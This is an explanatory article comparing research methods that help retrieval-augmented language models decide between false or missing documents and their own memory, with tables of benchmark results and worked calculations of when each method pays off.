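The last column is calculated from the other two. If a method loses L points on right documents and gains G points on wrong ones, it raises the overall score when the share of wrong documents is above L/(L + G).

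The model's confidence in its memory was a better guide than its confidence in the document, probably because a clearly written document makes the model confident in the document's answer even when that answer is false. The simplest method, a warning with the question placed before the document, lost the least accuracy when the evidence was good.

Step-by-step reasoning had the best overall score, at 69.5%. That is about halfway between the 59% from memory and the limit of 79.5%.

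These scores depend on half the documents being wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest 50% as a default confidence threshold for keeping the closed-book answer, and the rule above gives that threshold when d is 50%. If 95% of a company's documents were right, the model should keep its own answer only when it was more than 95% confident. A developer who copied the benchmark's threshold would make the model reject many good documents.

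Llama-3-8B, a smaller model, reasoned less well about which source to trust, so the researchers trained it. They had it write one argument for trusting the correct source and another for trusting the incorrect one, then used preference training to make it favour the first. After training, its accuracy was 82% with correct documents and 42% with incorrect ones, compared with 92% and 10% under the ordinary prompt.

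### Rewarding answers from memory

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for ignoring a false document only if the model sometimes does so during training. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) addresses this with a method called Knowledgeable-R1, in which the model answers each question both with and without the documents. Training then treats the answers written without documents as possible responses to the prompt that contains them.

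Each answer earns a reward r for being correct, and the method compares that reward with the others for the same prompt:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation.

Training makes an answer more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. For answers from memory, the method multiplies negative values of A by a factor β between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training. On ConFiQA, the main dataset, β settled at 0.01 within eight steps, so right answers from memory received full credit and wrong ones received almost no penalty. Answers written with the documents received a separate bonus, so the model still learned to use the documents.

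Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, present TRACE, a method that trains a model on debates. The model being trained proposes answers, a stronger model criticises them, and a third decides when to stop. Training makes the correct answers from these debates more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Another term in the training objective discourages the model from stopping halfway through an answer. The debates are needed only for training, so they do not slow down the finished model.

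The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three datasets for each kind of passage (right, wrong and partly relevant). "Standard training" is ordinary reinforcement learning with the documents in the prompt.

| Passages | No passages supplied | Ordinary prompt | Standard training | Knowledgeable-R1 | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 69% | 78% | 77% | 90% |
| Wrong | 28% | 11% | 24% | 37% | 41% |
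| Right and wrong together | 30% | 60% | 75% | 76% | 91% |
| Irrelevant | 64% | 62% | 67% | 68% | 69% |
| Partly relevant | 17% | 16% | 25% | 27% | 26% |

Compared with standard training, Knowledgeable-R1 scored about 13 points higher when the passages were wrong and about 1 point lower when they were right, so it does better overall if more than about 8% of questions come with wrong passages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the threshold is about 21%, because the gain was smaller and the loss larger. The paper reports that giving more weight to answers written with the documents removes the loss on right passages and keeps most of the gain on wrong ones.

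Better choice between sources explains only part of the gain. On one of the three datasets with wrong passages, accuracy rose from 19.7% under standard training to 37.3% under Knowledgeable-R1. Before training, the model knew 25.8% of these answers from memory. Accuracy rose by 33.1 points on those questions and by 12.2 points on the rest:

0.258 × 33.1 + 0.742 × 12.2 ≈ 8.5 + 9.1 = 17.6 points.

About half of the gain came from questions that the untrained model had answered wrongly from memory. The trained model could not have got these right by returning to its old answer, so the training must also have improved its recall, its reasoning or the form of its answers.

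The paper's headline gain of about 23 points covers only questions that Qwen had answered correctly from memory. On single-fact questions within that group, the gain was 3.5 points.

TRACE seems to avoid the trade-off altogether, since it beat standard training on both right and wrong passages. But its scores for the other methods are identical to those in the Knowledgeable-R1 paper, so those methods were probably not rerun under the same conditions. Across the six datasets with right or wrong passages, TRACE averaged 65.5% and Knowledgeable-R1 57.0%. Without the debates TRACE still reached 62.8%, so they account for about a third of its lead. Removing the term for complete answers lowered the score further, to 61.4%. Some of TRACE's advantage therefore comes from giving complete answers, because the scoring required an exact match and "First" scored zero when the reference was "First Lady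 of the United States".

### Adjusting each word

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, leave the model's weights unchanged. Their method, Intent-Guided Decoding, calculates the probability of each possible next word y in three ways: with the user's prompt, with an instruction to follow the documents, and from memory. The memory probabilities are an average over three wordings of the prompt. If the model clearly and consistently prefers its remembered answer, and the user's prompt does not favour the document's, the method simply returns the remembered one. Otherwise it combines the probabilities:

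p(y) ∝ p_user(y) · [p_document(y) / p_memory(y)]^λ.

A positive λ gives more weight to the documents, much as in context-aware decoding, and a negative λ gives more weight to memory. The method changes λ from word to word and keeps it near zero when the documents and memory agree.

Suppose the user's prompt gives "1931" a probability of 40% and "1913" 60%. Following the guidebook, the model would give "1931" 10%, and from memory it would give it 90%. With λ = −0.5, the odds of "1931" rise from 2/3 to

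(2/3) · [(1/9) / 9]^(−0.5) = (2/3) · 9 = 6,

which is a probability of 86%. The formula would favour memory just as strongly if "1931" were the mistake, so the result depends on choosing the right sign for λ. Intent-Guided Decoding starts from the user's instruction. If the user wants the truth, it gives the documents a starting weight of 30%, and if the user wants an answer from the documents, 90%. It then adjusts for how certain the model is under each prompt.

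The table averages five models that received the instruction to put the truth first.

| Method | Accuracy with right documents | Accuracy with false documents |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 44% | 68% |
| Ordinary RAG with a warning | 82% | 26% |
| Keep the closed-book answer if confident in it | 56% | 57% |
| MADAM-RAG, in which several agents compare the documents | 63% | 47% |
| Intent-Guided Decoding | 78% | 60% |

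By the same calculation as before, Intent-Guided Decoding does better than ordinary RAG on average if more than about 10% of questions come with false documents. The other two alternatives do better only above about 45%. The real threshold for Intent-Guided Decoding may be higher, because the two columns use different questions. The models could answer 68% of the questions from memory in the false-document tests but only 44% in the others, which favours any method that falls back on memory.

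When the user asked for answers from the documents, the method followed false documents at least as often as ordinary RAG did. The same system can therefore report what a contract contains or try to establish whether it is true, which answers one of the objections to a fixed policy. But the user or developer still has to specify which they want.

### Comparing the two answers in the prompt

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, try to achieve something similar with a prompt alone. Their method, Context-Driven Decomposition, has the model work through five steps:

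1. Give the answer that the documents imply.
2. Give the answer it would give from its own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the claim responsible and check it against established facts.
5. Choose a final answer.

The second answer is not a true closed-book answer, because the documents are still in the prompt and may influence it.

In their hardest test, each of 500 questions came with a single document, which stated a common misconception about the subject. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 15% correctly with ordinary RAG and 62% with the five steps. The researchers did not test the model without documents, so it is unclear how many of these questions it could already answer correctly on its own.

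A larger test used 2,250 questions, each with both a clean document and a corrupted one. The five steps raised accuracy on corrupted documents from 63.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it on clean ones from 84.9% to 67.2%. The method would therefore improve overall accuracy only if more than half of the questions came with corrupted documents. Strangely, the method was also more accurate with corrupted documents than with clean ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that many corrupted documents still contained enough evidence for the right answer, and that partial or hedged answers may have received credit.

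A much simpler prompt, which told the model to use the documents but override them when they contradicted established facts, achieved about two-thirds of the improvement, scoring 73.5% on the corrupted documents. The remaining gain came mainly from documents with a swapped name or a logical contradiction, where a single claim was wrong. For changed dates and distracting evidence, the five steps did little better than ordinary RAG.

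On three Claude models, the gains with corrupted documents were only 2 to 5 points. Gemini wrote the corrupted documents, which may explain why they misled Gemini more often than Claude.

### Filtering before the model answers

A developer could instead remove bad text before the model answers, or use a check to decide when a question needs extra care. This still requires judging which text is wrong. The results so far are modest. When Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o delete untruthful sentences from a document and answer from the rest, its average score over right and wrong documents rose only from 53.9% to 55.1%. GPT-4o mini's fell from 51.7% to 49.4%. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an instruction to remove implausible claims raised Gemini's accuracy on corrupted documents by about 3 points.

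Chen and colleagues also built a gate that scores how strongly a document contradicts the model's own answer. The gate sent the 30% of questions with the strongest conflicts through all five steps and the rest through ordinary RAG. Accuracy on the corrupted documents was 68.5%. Choosing 30% of the questions at random would have given an expected

0.7 × 63.0 + 0.3 × 78.1 = 67.5%,

so the gate added only about 1 point. A filter saves little if it cannot find the questions that need it.

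### Learning when to abstain

When the documents do not contain the answer, choosing between sources may matter less than reporting that the evidence is missing. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide explicitly whether the evidence is missing. They built examples from passages found by several search methods, made sure that half included the supporting passage, and removed it from the rest.

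The model earns 0.5 points for using the right format and 1 more for correctly stating whether the evidence is sufficient. If the evidence is sufficient, the model can earn further points for quoting the key evidence and answering correctly. If it is not, the model may answer from memory with a warning, and the training neither rewards nor penalises that answer. A model given only the engineering article could therefore warn that the article gives no opening date, then give 1931 from memory.

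| Model and dataset | Correct when the evidence was sufficient, before → after training | Reported missing evidence when it was insufficient, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, research papers | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, research papers | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

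In the first three rows, the models became better at recognising missing evidence and lost at most 4.5 points of accuracy. In the last row, Llama had been far too cautious, and training mostly made it answer more often. The right-hand column counts any response with a warning as a success, so it does not show how often the remembered answers were true.

Training data can also teach a model the wrong behavior. Zhang and colleagues showed this with PFaithBench, their benchmark of paired sufficient and insufficient texts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers when the text was sufficient and refusals when it was not. In two versions, the two kinds of text came from different datasets. The third, PairContext, paired each question with both kinds.

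| Training | Questions needing several facts: over-answered / over-abstained | Questions needing one fact: over-answered / over-abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% / 6.5% | 45.4% / 6.0% |
| Sufficient texts for several-fact questions, insufficient texts for one-fact questions | 63.4% / 2.6% | 1.4% / 61.7% |
| The reverse | 3.3% / 95.6% | 83.2% / 1.1% |
| PairContext | 18.1% / 10.6% | 13.7% / 7.7% |

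With mismatched datasets, the model mostly learned to answer one type of question and refuse the other. PairContext removed this shortcut, because the question no longer indicated whether the text was sufficient. Zhang and colleagues also found that more training on answerable questions increased over-answering, while more training on unanswerable ones increased over-abstention.

PairContext teaches a model to notice missing evidence, but not false evidence. PFaithBench includes questions with counterfactual texts, for which it counts the text's false answer as correct. The trained model gave that answer 47% of the time, up from 30%. A developer who wants protection from false documents would need to train for that as well, and GRACE does not train for it either.

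### How artificial are the conflicts?

Nearly all of the large gains on false evidence were measured on text that researchers or language models had altered. The altered text includes the wrong passages used to test Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE, all three false-document sets for Intent-Guided Decoding, and the corrupted documents for Context-Driven Decomposition. The hardest test of Context-Driven Decomposition uses real, common misconceptions, but the researchers inserted them directly instead of finding them through a search.

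Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE take their wrong passages from ConFiQA, which Bi and colleagues introduced with Context-DPO. Context-DPO trained models to accept the kind of false passage that the two newer methods train them to reject. A model trained on such passages might learn to recognise signs of editing that an ordinary false document would lack.

One result in the table for Qwen2.5-7B fits this possibility. When right and wrong passages appeared together, TRACE scored 91%, although the untrained model could answer only 30% of the questions from memory. A model that answered from memory when it could and otherwise picked a passage at random would score about 65%, so TRACE must have learned some other way to identify the right passage or work out the answer. It may have used general knowledge about which claims were plausible, but the experiments cannot rule out that it used clues left by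 the editing.

The gains were smaller on the partly relevant passages, where TRACE averaged 26% and standard training 25%. Those datasets contain natural distractors rather than planted falsehoods, so they test a different skill, one that many real searches require.

Huang, Chen and colleagues have the best evidence on errors written by people. Their dataset, RedditQA, uses Reddit posts with real factual mistakes. Adding a warning to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on these posts from 12.5% to 79.0%, but lowered its accuracy on correct documents from 96.0% to 91.5%. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o had selected posts whose claims it labeled wrong or uncertain, so the dataset may leave out mistakes that a similar model would fail to detect.

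### What if the model does not know the answer?

The main objection to all of these methods is that a model cannot check a claim about something it has never learned, as with the sales calls in Balakavi's study. If the only document is wrong and the model does not know the answer, better judgement can at most lead it to abstain.

The results of Huang, Chen and colleagues show this limit. GPT-4o mini knew 81% of the RedditQA answers, and its best score with wrong documents was about 80%. On ClashEval, it knew only 20% and scored at most 25%. (A score can slightly exceed closed-book accuracy because a different prompt, or a clue in the wrong document, may help the model find the answer.)

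A model can also be confident and wrong, which leads it to reject good evidence. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 31% of the questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, from memory and 94% with ordinary RAG. When the system kept the answers from memory that the model was confident about, accuracy fell to 49%. The problem also affects questions whose answers change over time. On FreshQA, which includes many such questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy with correct documents was 91% with the ordinary prompt and 70% after the preference training described earlier.

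A correct update and a false claim can look the same to a model. If a new survey showed that the Tarnhollow Bridge opened in 1932, a model that had learned 1931 could reject the survey for the same reason as the misprinted guidebook. Most of the false-document tests treat the answer that models learned in training as correct, so they reward a preference for memory and seldom show the errors it causes.

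One partial reply to the objection is that low confidence is useful even when the model lacks the answer. Under the rule d > c, a model with low confidence in its memory should follow a document from a generally reliable collection. This keeps it from replacing good documents with guesses, though it does not detect errors in the collection.

Agreement between documents provides information that does not depend on memory. Suppose each of two independent documents is right 70% of the time, and both give the same date. Even if we assume that two wrong documents would always give the same wrong date, the odds that the shared date is right are

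(0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4,

or a probability of 84%. If the second document is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 70%. Agreement therefore helps only if the system can tell independent sources from copies. Naphade's results on paraphrased paragraphs suggest that models are poor at this. The results for MADAM-RAG also show that comparing documents can be costly, because its accuracy with right documents was 19 points below that of ordinary RAG.

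Source quality may be the most useful signal for private files. A developer can decide in advance that a signed price list outranks a sales call, or that a current policy outranks an old one. Balakavi's code worked this way. It checked sales calls against company records and needed no prior knowledge of the prices.

None of the methods in this section is designed to use a document's author, publisher or date. Intent-Guided Decoding scores the quality of the passage it relies on, but doesn't consider where the passage came from. A developer could give a model a realistic value of d by checking a sample of documents from each source and recording how often they are right. If the price list were right 99% of the time and old emails 60%, the model could answer from the price list and add a warning to anything it found only in an email, even if it knew nothing about the product.
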